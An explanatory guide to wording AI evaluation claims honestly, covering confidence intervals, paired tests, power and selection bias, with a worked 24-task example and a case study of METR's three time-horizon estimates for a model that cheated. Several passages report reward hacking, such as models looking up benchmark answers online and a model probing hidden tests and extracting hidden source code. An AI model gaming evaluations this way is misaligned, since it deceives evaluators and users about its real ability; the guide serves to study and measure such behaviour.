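# How to report weak AI evaluations honestly

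## What an evaluation report claims

An AI evaluation is a test in which evaluators give an AI system a set of problems and score its answers. They then report the scores, usually with a few sentences about what the scores mean. Companies publish these reports when they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups publish their own. Important decisions depend on them. For example, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* ties accurate measurement to the company's choices about safety and deployment. Many evaluations are weak because they contain few tasks, a model can exploit flaws in the scoring, or the developers had already used the same problems while building the system. A weak evaluation can still support a true and useful claim if evaluators word the claim to fit the evidence.

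### From an attempt to a score

A task is one problem in an evaluation, with instructions and a way of scoring the result. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks. The harness is the software that runs the model on the tasks and gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score always measures the model and harness together. Model outputs vary from run to run, so careful evaluators run each task several times.

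A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then scores each attempt. For coding tasks it is usually a program. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark of bug reports from popular Python projects, and it counts an attempt as a success if the tests that used to fail now pass and nothing else breaks. Evaluators also keep a reference solution (for code, the "gold patch"), a known correct answer that proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts correct work. In training, the grader's score is the reward, the number the model is trained to increase. A faulty grader can therefore distort what a model learns as well as what an evaluator measures.

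Graders can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an agent. If an agent says it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that reads only the conversation will still award the point. By contrast, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen, but was marked as failing.

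An exploit is a way to earn the score without doing the intended work. A model is reward hacking when it uses an exploit, in training or in testing, and a task is hackable if somebody has shown that at least one exploit works on it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, judges such cases by what the evaluator intended. The measurement suffers whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST cites the evaluation company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

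An evaluation produces the fraction of attempted tasks that a model passed, but the reader wants to know what the model can do. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that scores 82% on a benchmark. According to the paper, this does not mean that the agent has 82% of the intended capability, because that inference depends on how well the grader's verdicts track the capability. For the widely used agent benchmarks that the paper examines, nobody had assessed this in a form that the paper's own model could use. In such cases, the paper advises evaluators to say that the assessment is missing, rather than assume that the grader is sound or invent a figure for its reliability.

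### Three claims and the evidence for them

Evaluation reports are especially likely to overstate three claims: that the reward is robust, that the model has improved, and that the result generalises. A high score alone does not establish any of them.

A robust reward or grader is one whose exploits are absent or hard to find, and the only way to learn that is to search for them. The report therefore has to say which person or model did the searching, what it could see, and how much it tried. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three frontier models, explicitly instructed to hack the reward, probed 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without access to the grader's source code. A grader that withstood this audit might still be exploited by a stronger model, or by the same three models if they could read the source code. A repaired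 grader may also have other weaknesses, and the paper concludes that a new search has to follow each repair.

Auditors usually summarise their findings as an attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which a named attacker earns the score through an exploit. This rate depends on how persistent the attacker is. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) shows this for a related problem, in which attackers plant malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. The original attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time. Two rounds of revision did not raise the rate, and an attacker who stopped there would have reported 10.7%, but with sixteen attempts per task it rose to 17.9%. The paper takes the modest rise as a sign of robustness, which is fair as long as the claim specifies the attacker and the sixteen attempts. Comparing rates between systems takes more care. *Comparison requires valid measurement*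 (2026) argues that running the same procedure on two systems gives comparable results only if the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure in both.

A claim that a model has improved rests on a difference between two scores, which must be larger than the noise, the amount by which scores move when the model has not changed. Across 60,000 recorded attempts by agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even at the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. Hardware adds to the noise. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same harness, changed only the computing resources, and saw a gap of 6 points between the tightest and the most generous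 allocation. They advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

A two-point gain between two single runs is very weak evidence of improvement. Repeated runs of both models under the same conditions can strengthen it, as can a confidence interval for the difference. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method whose ranges contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%.

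An average can also hide an uneven result. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared leading models in pairs on ten public leaderboards and applied three lenient checks to the winner of each pair. The lead had to be more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, the winner had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, and the lead had to remain when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one check. Having more tasks did not always help. On a knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects, failures were about as common with all 57 as with a sample of 7, which Oh attributes to real differences between the subjects.

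A result generalises if it also holds for tasks that the evaluator did not run. Evaluators can test this with a held-out set, which contains tasks reserved for the final measurement and never used to train, tune or select the model. Developers who adjust a system while watching its score on certain tasks tend to fit the system to those tasks, even unintentionally. *EvoSafeHarness* used an automated search to find safer harnesses, with a component that guarded against rules that only worked on the search tasks. Without this component, the search selected harnesses that scored as well or better on the search tasks but 19.5 points lower on average on held-out tasks. A rule that depends on a particular file name, for instance, passes every search task containing that file but may do nothing elsewhere.

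Some institutions now keep held-out tasks for everyone. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But results on a held-out set apply only to tasks like those in the set. Princeton University researchers who studied 14 frontier models point to a growing number of field reports in which agents perform differently in deployment than on benchmarks, which can happen with secret benchmarks too.

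### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

"Accuracy" can mean performance on the tasks in a benchmark or on a much larger class of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally separates the two. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

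Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks and the model solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Benchmark accuracy is the average (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*. Generalised accuracy is the expected value of *p* for a task drawn from the wider population. The share of tasks passed can estimate both, so they are easy to confuse, but the uncertainty differs. An evaluator who ran every task a thousand times would know the benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but would still be uncertain about the generalised accuracy, because another *n* tasks from the same population might have been easier or harder.

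Confidence intervals for generalised accuracy are wider for this reason, which can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives results for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For such a pair, an evaluator may write that one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but not that it is better at questions of this kind in general.

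A small change in wording can turn a statement about a benchmark into a statement about generalised accuracy. Suppose a team gives a coding model 100 database-repair tasks, and the model passes 60. "The model solved 60 of the 100 tasks" is a statement about the benchmark. "The model solves 60% of database-repair tasks" switches to the present tense and drops "the" before "tasks", which makes it a statement about all tasks of that type. To defend the second sentence, the team would have to explain which population of tasks it means and why its 100 tasks represent that population. That is hard to do if it picked them because they were easy to grade.

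### The strongest defensible claim

The strongest defensible claim is the most informative statement that the evidence supports. It rules out overclaiming, which goes further than the evidence, and also underclaiming, which stops short of what the evidence has established. Suppose that the team in the database example ran each task once, had tuned its harness on the same 100 tasks, and never searched the grader for exploits. It could describe its score in any of these ways:

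- Inflated: "The model can reliably repair most database faults."
- Empty: "The model shows promise in database repair, although benchmarks have limitations and results may vary."
- Right: "In one run per task, the model passed the automatic tests on 60 of 100 database-repair tasks. We had tuned its harness on these tasks and did not search the tests for exploits, so 60% may overstate how often it would repair a new fault."

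The inflated version describes passed tests as repairs and generalizes from 100 tasks to all tasks. The word "reliably" is also unsupported, because one run per task can't show consistency. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The empty version would be true of almost any model on almost any benchmark, and it omits the team's only finding, the 60. The last version keeps that number and adds the two facts a reader needs to use it.

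Oh objects to describing narrow evidence in expansive language, not to small evaluations themselves. When a model's lead is narrow or inconsistent, Oh recommends phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" over "state-of-the-art". Oh accepts that an average score helps people pick a good model, but objects to presenting it as proof of general superiority.

Researchers have paid less attention to underclaiming, which Bowman (2021) describes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* as making scholarly claims that make current systems look less capable than they are. He cites a 2017 study in which slightly altered passages caused errors in the reading-comprehension systems of the day. Researchers later cited the study as evidence about "current" systems, although by 2019 newer models had already cut the error rate on those passages by about half. Bowman argues that such claims make researchers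 less credible to people who run AI systems and can see that the systems work, and that they leave society less prepared for more capable ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to make it fail.

Cautious wording can hide a flaw in an evaluation just as easily. If a team has demonstrated exploits on a dozen of its own tasks but writes only that "automatic graders are imperfect", it has understated its most important finding.

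*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) offers a procedure for wording a claim. The report's author first writes down the exact inference the scores are meant to support and the conditions under which it would hold, then gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to fit that evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) and the work it builds on tie the burden of proof to the particular claim, so the same data may be enough to support one claim but not another.

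### Limitations that change the conclusion

Whether a limitation matters also depends on what the report claims. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that passed 334 of those 477 tasks would score 70.0%. On the full benchmark, it would score 66.8% (334 of 500) if it failed all the missing tasks and 71.4% (357 of 500) if it passed them all. A report could safely claim that the model solves more than half of the benchmark and list the missing tasks as a limitation, but it could not safely claim that the model beats a rival with 69%, because the missing tasks could reverse the order.

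An author can test each limitation by assuming the worst about it and rereading the main claim. If the claim still holds, a line in the limitations section is enough. Otherwise, the author has to change the claim, and disclosing the limitation further down is not a substitute. For example, an author who writes in the summary that a result generalises, but mentions in the appendix that there was no held-out set, has disclosed the problem and kept the false conclusion. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft voluntary guidance from January 2026, covers how to report results, but an author can't use any checklist to decide which limitations are serious before settling on a claim.

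## A worked example with 24 tasks and no held-out set

The team and all the numbers in this example are made up. The team takes a language model that repairs faulty programs, trains it once, and tests it on the same 24 tasks before and after training, with one attempt per task.

| | Passed after | Failed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Failed before | 7 | 6 | 13 |
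| Total | 16 | 8 | 24 |

The team has no held-out set, and it watched the scores on these 24 tasks while it developed the training. It also set a second model to work as an attacker. The attacker made ten attempts to cheat on each task, without seeing the grader's source code, and found no exploit. The team's report then makes three claims:

- "The reward is robust to reward hacking."
- "Our training method improves program repair, raising the success rate from 46% to 67%."
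- "The improvement generalises to new programs."

The statistics needed to check these claims are old and mostly simple, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, notes that evaluators have adopted them unevenly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

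### The uncertainty in each score

The model passed 11 of the 24 tasks (45.8%) before training and 16 (66.7%) after. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Each score is then an estimate of the model's accuracy on that population.

Miller advises evaluators to report a standard error with every score, which measures how far the score would typically move if the team drew a different set of tasks. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After training, the standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 24), or 9.6 percentage points, so the interval is about 48% to 86%. Before training, the interval is about 26% to 66%.

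These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller applies it to evaluations with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that many of today's most useful evaluations are small because expert-written tasks are expensive. Their examples include a set of 15 competition mathematics problems and a benchmark of 75 machine-learning contests. They argue that on small sets the normal approximation usually gives intervals that are too narrow, and that it breaks down when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that passes all 24 of 24 tasks gets an interval of zero width, as if its success were certain, and one that passes 23 gets an interval from 88% to an impossible 104%.

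Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating evaluations with known true success rates. They drew 100 rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, normal intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, also fell short.

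Two alternatives performed well. One is a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which success rates are plausible and updates it with the results. The other is the Wilson interval, which takes a little more algebra than the normal interval but needs no such starting assumption. It includes every possible true rate *θ* for which the observed score is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from *θ* instead of from the observed score. Solving for the two end points gives

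(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For the 24 tasks, the Wilson interval is about 28% to 65% before training and 47% to 82% after. The normal intervals were similar because both scores are near the middle of the scale. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they argue for switching because the alternatives are just as easy to compute, no worse on large sets and much better on small ones. The choice of method matters a great deal for the team's "no exploits" claim, which rests on a count of zero.

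### Comparing the same tasks before and after

The overlap between the two Wilson intervals doesn't show whether the model improved. Each interval includes uncertainty about whether the 24 tasks happened to be easy or hard. Since the model was tested on the same tasks both times, an easy set would have raised both scores, so much of that uncertainty cancels out in the difference. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the two results on each task.

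In the constructed case, the change is +1 on seven tasks, −1 on two, and 0 on the other fifteen. The average is 5/24, or +20.8 points. The variance of these changes is (9 − 25/24)/23 = 0.346. Miller's standard error for a paired difference is the square root of this variance divided by the number of tasks, √(0.346/24), or 12.0 points. The 95% interval is about −3 to +44 points.

If the team had combined the two standard errors without pairing the results by task, the interval would have been about −7 to +48. Pairing helps more when the same tasks tend to be hard both times. Here the correlation between the two sets of results is only 0.30, so the paired standard error is 84% of the unpaired one. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compares models on the same 100 questions before and after training, and its paired standard errors ranged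 from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. Miller calls the gain "free" because it requires no extra tests, and recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation when comparing two models.

The paired interval still uses the normal approximation, so the same objection about small samples applies. In simulations of paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference too rarely on small sets, and they recommend a Bayesian interval instead. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap below 100 items, and built a statistics package that does not report results on fewer than 15. Arawjo finds that a Bayesian method designed for small paired tests performs worse beyond about 125 items, so no single method suits every size. The Bonett–Price interval is a simple correction that adds one imaginary task to each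 kind of disagreement before calculating. For the constructed case it gives about −5 to +43 points, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.

The exact version of McNemar's test avoids the normal approximation and uses only the nine tasks on which the result changed. If training had made no difference, each of these tasks would have been as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a fair coin toss. The chance of seven or more heads in nine tosses is (36 + 9 + 1)/512, or 9.0%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time even if training did nothing (*p* ≈ 0.18). Researchers conventionally require less than 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

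The test does not use the fifteen tasks with no change. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the same test to compare a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama, excludes such cases as uninformative. An approximate version of the test is adequate for larger samples, and the software library *evalci* (2026) switches to it once the number of changed results reaches 25, well above the nine here.

With so few changed results, a single task can decide whether the difference counts as significant. If one of the two tasks the model lost had been a gain, the split would have been eight to one and *p* would have been 0.04, so the team could have reported a significant improvement on almost the same evidence.

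### How many tasks would be enough

An evaluation's power is the chance that it detects an improvement of a given size if the improvement is real. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks required:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest gain the team wants to detect, and *V* is the variance of the change on a single task. 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose the team wants to detect a 10-point gain, and results change on 9 of 24 tasks, or 37.5%, as they did here. Then *V* is 0.375 − 0.10² = 0.365, and *n* is 7.85 × 0.365 / 0.01, or about 287. A formula for McNemar's test, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces to Connor (1987), gives 292. The team would need about 290 tasks, twelve times as many as it has.

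This estimate is rough because the disagreement rate comes from the same 24 tasks. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 21% to 57%, so the team could need anywhere from about 160 to 440 tasks with pairing. Without pairing, it would need about 370 tasks at the pass rates it observed. Pairing can save more than this. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that pairing made the tests a median of 2.15 times as efficient across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard.

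The formula can also be solved for the smallest gain that 24 tasks can detect with 80% power, which is about 30 points at the same rate of disagreement. The team could have calculated this before running anything by guessing the rate of disagreement, and Miller recommends doing so to decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

More attempts per task would help up to a point. Miller divides the noise in a score into two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from the randomness of the model's answers, and repeated attempts reduce only the second. In his illustration, where tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, a second attempt cuts the variance of a score by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under the assumptions of his example for comparing two models, a team with 24 tasks could detect a gain of about 22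 points with ten attempts per task, or 19 points with unlimited attempts. To detect smaller gains, the team needs more tasks. Miller also warns against turning down the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the differences between tasks larger.

These calculations all assume that the tasks are independent. If the team had written four tasks for each of six programs, the model might succeed or fail on all four together, and the 24 tasks would carry as little information as six. Miller addresses this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for how closely results agree within each group. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also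 fails on small sets, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every size they tried.

### What the missing held-out set does

The interval of −3 to +44 points also assumes that the team chose the trained model without using these 24 tasks. But teams often save several copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, test them all on the evaluation tasks, and report the best.

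Suppose the team saved five checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50%. On 24 tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.25/24), or 10.2 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 12 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint would therefore score about 62% on average, 12 points above its true rate, although it is no better than the other four.

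Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for a system that tests several candidate changes and keeps the best. The winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*, where *σ* is the spread of the measured results, *κ* is how far above the mean the highest result is expected to be, in units of *σ* (1.16 for five candidates), and *h*² is the share of a measured lead that is real on average. If the candidates are equally good, *h*² is zero and the whole lead is luck. The bias shrinks as the true differences between candidates grow, because more of the lead is real. The formula also has a term for errors that the candidates share, and this term is zero only when the selection tasks are fresh.

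The 12-point figure assumes that the five scores are independent, which is unlikely for checkpoints from one training run. They tend to fail the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all five scores together. Luck that all five share doesn't affect which one scores best, so the inflation comes only from luck that differs between them. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), which reduces it to about 8 points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 5 at 0.8.

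Selection can bias a result even if the team has only one candidate, because a team that publishes only when the score goes up is selecting for good luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change whose harm equals one standard deviation of the noise. The measurement still shows a gain about 16% of the time, and those gains overstate the true effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. In the constructed case, where the standard error is 12 points, training that made the model 12 points worse would appear to help about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 6 points.

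A held-out set removes this bias because luck on the selection tasks does not carry over to new ones. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this idea to leaderboards. It splits each benchmark's tasks at random 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring them on the other, so the winner's score is unbiased. The team could split its tasks too, but only 12 would be left for the final measurement, and a checkpoint that passed 8 of them would have a Wilson interval from 39% to 86%. It would be better to choose the checkpoint using other tasks. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models interpret implied meaning, generated a separate set of questions for choosing a checkpoint, fixed the selection rule, and shared no items between that set and its four test benchmarks.

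No formula can correct for everything the team did while it watched the scores. The team knows it had five checkpoints, but it didn't count how often a developer read a failed attempt, adjusted the training data and tried again. Without a held-out set, it cannot tell how much of the 21-point gain came from these adjustments.

### One training run

The second claim also attributes the result to the training method, although the team trained only once. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, which researchers control with a number called a seed. With a different seed, the same method produces a different model. The team's interval accounts for variation in which tasks were drawn, but not for variation between training runs.

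This variation can be large enough to overturn conclusions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three runs that differed only in their seed. That was more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested, and it invalidated five conclusions already in the draft. Other properties varied little. All three models always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. A single run can therefore be adequate for some measurements and useless for others, and the only way to find out is to train again. The 7.7-point figure comes from one model family, and the study warns that applying it elsewhere is an assumption.

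*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model, reports smaller variation. Over three seeds, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one agent's was 6.9 on coding tasks.

With 24 tasks, this would barely widen the team's interval, because the standard error is 12 points and the standard deviation between training runs is only 3. The standard error would fall to about 3.5 points with 290 tasks, and differences between training runs could then add just as much uncertainty. A larger test set would therefore let the team make a firm claim about this checkpoint, but they would still need several runs to make one about the method.

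### Finding no exploits

The attacker tried all 24 tasks and found no exploit. The normal approximation is useless here, because it gives 0% plus or minus nothing. A better approach is to ask how common hackable tasks could be without the attacker finding any. If this attacker can exploit a share *q* of all similar tasks, the chance that it fails on 24 tasks drawn at random is (1 − *q*)²⁴. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 12%. (A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that Bowyer and colleagues consider somewhat too cautious, would put it at 14%.)

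Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do mentally. Such evidence accumulates slowly, since the attacker would have to fail on about 300 tasks to bring the bound down to 1%.

The sample size for a claim about tasks is 24. The attacker made ten attempts on each task, but ten attempts on one task show little about other tasks. The team therefore can't use the bound of about 1.2% that zero successes in 240 attempts would give.

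The bound also requires the 24 tasks to be a random sample of the tasks that the claim covers. If the team chose tasks with unusually careful graders, the bound does not apply to the rest. If all 24 share grading code, their weaknesses are not independent. The bound holds only for this attacker, making ten attempts per task without seeing the source code.

### A real trial with few successes

The same caution applies to any study that finds no difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The study was careful in that the researchers registered their plan in advance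 and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks.

Only nine people succeeded: four with AI help (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned a test based on the normal approximation, but because so few people had succeeded, they replaced it with an exact test before they learned who was in which group. The exact test gave a *p*-value of 0.759 for the hypothesis that AI helps.

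The interval is compatible with AI help cutting completion by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so it does not justify a headline that AI made no difference. "No significant difference" means that the data could not distinguish the effect from zero. To show that there was no important effect, the researchers would have needed an interval that excluded every effect large enough to matter.

The trial had too little power for that. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did. At the 6.6% completion rate observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Its chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds was 73%.

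The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimate that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model's assumptions hold. This estimate uses far more of the data than the nine completions, but it deserves less weight than a planned result because the researchers designed the analysis after the fact. It also covers success on individual tasks, so it doesn't replace the result for the whole sequence.

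Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That is more careful than "no effect", but the main outcome alone does not support it, because the interval includes an increase from 6.6% to 17%. The strongest claim the trial supports about completion is that it found no clear difference and had too few successes to rule out a large one. On single tasks, the evidence favours a modest benefit but does not rule out a small harm. Both statements apply to mid-2025 models, and the researchers warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

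### The three claims rewritten

The fictional team can now revise its report without withdrawing any data. Each new claim includes something the original left out.

The claim "The reward is robust to reward hacking" becomes "A second model tried ten times to cheat on each of 24 tasks, without seeing the grader's code, and found no exploit. If these tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks that this attacker could exploit is about 12%. We tested no other attacker."

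The claim "Our training method improves program repair, raising the success rate from 46% to 67%" becomes "The checkpoint from our one training run passed 16 of 24 tasks, compared with 11 before training, with one attempt per task. The difference is +21 points (95% interval −3 to +44, exact McNemar *p* = 0.18). This is consistent with a large improvement or with none, and we do not know whether a second training run would give the same result."

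"The improvement generalises to new programs" becomes "We have not tested the model on new programs. We used the same 24 tasks throughout development, so both the 67% and the gain may be too high, and we cannot estimate by how much without a held-out set."

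## METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The intervals in the constructed example were calculated on the assumption that every recorded pass was real. That assumption was the main problem in an evaluation published in June 2026 by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, before its release. The same set of attempts gave a score of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR published all three figures and endorsed none of them.

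According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart of scores obsessively, and AI companies compete for the highest place on it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The chart shows each model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish them much faster than people do.

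METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. These professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies mainly on expert estimates.

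The model then attempts each task about six times. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success *p* from the human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length, where going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from eight hours to sixteen. The logarithmic scale suits tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.

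Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6. The formula predicts that it will pass 50% of 12-hour tasks and 80% of tasks a tenth as long, so its 80% time horizon is only about 72 minutes.

The measure has a ceiling because METR has few long tasks. The current set had 228 tasks when METR announced it in January, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). None takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

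Near the ceiling, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because the curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the original estimate to about 7 hours.

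### Three ways to count cheating

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task does not allow. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, which has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In some attempts, Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that prompt and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate describes Sol in this particular set-up.

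| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

To see how the rules can produce such different results, suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It cheats four times, passes honestly once and fails honestly once. Its success rate is 1/6 (17%) if cheating counts as failure, 1/2 (50%) if METR drops those attempts, and 5/6 (83%) if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats all six times, the same three rules give 0%, no data and 100%.

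Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work within the rules, which is what most users want to know. But it underestimates the model's ability if the model took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for the intended work, even though an exploit doesn't prove the model could have done it.

Dropping the attempts with detected cheating is fair only if the model would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look better than it is. Undetected cheating also counts as success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

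The 95% intervals do not cover any of this, because each assumes a single scoring rule. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, wider than the 5 to 40 hours for Sol under the standard rule. METR put the Opus estimate on its chart but would not call the Sol estimate robust, so interval width can't have been the deciding factor.

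Limitations matter most when they change the conclusion, as the choice of scoring rule does for Sol. One rule gives a time horizon well within METR's range, and another gives one about nine times as long as METR's longest task. Publishing only the first estimate would have hidden how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

### Why dropping the attempts widened the interval

METR reports that dropping the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks. A task is most informative about a model's horizon when the model might either pass or fail it. Any strong model passes nearly all five-minute tasks, so those results do little to distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 100. Only long tasks can do that, and METR had few to begin with.

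Without them, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data. Suppose the remaining results establish that a model passes 75% of four-hour tasks, but leave the steepness of the curve uncertain. The formula then gives *h* = 4 × 3^(1/*β*), which produces very different horizons:

| Steepness (*β*) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 hours |
| 0.6 | 25 hours |
| 0.4 | 62 hours |
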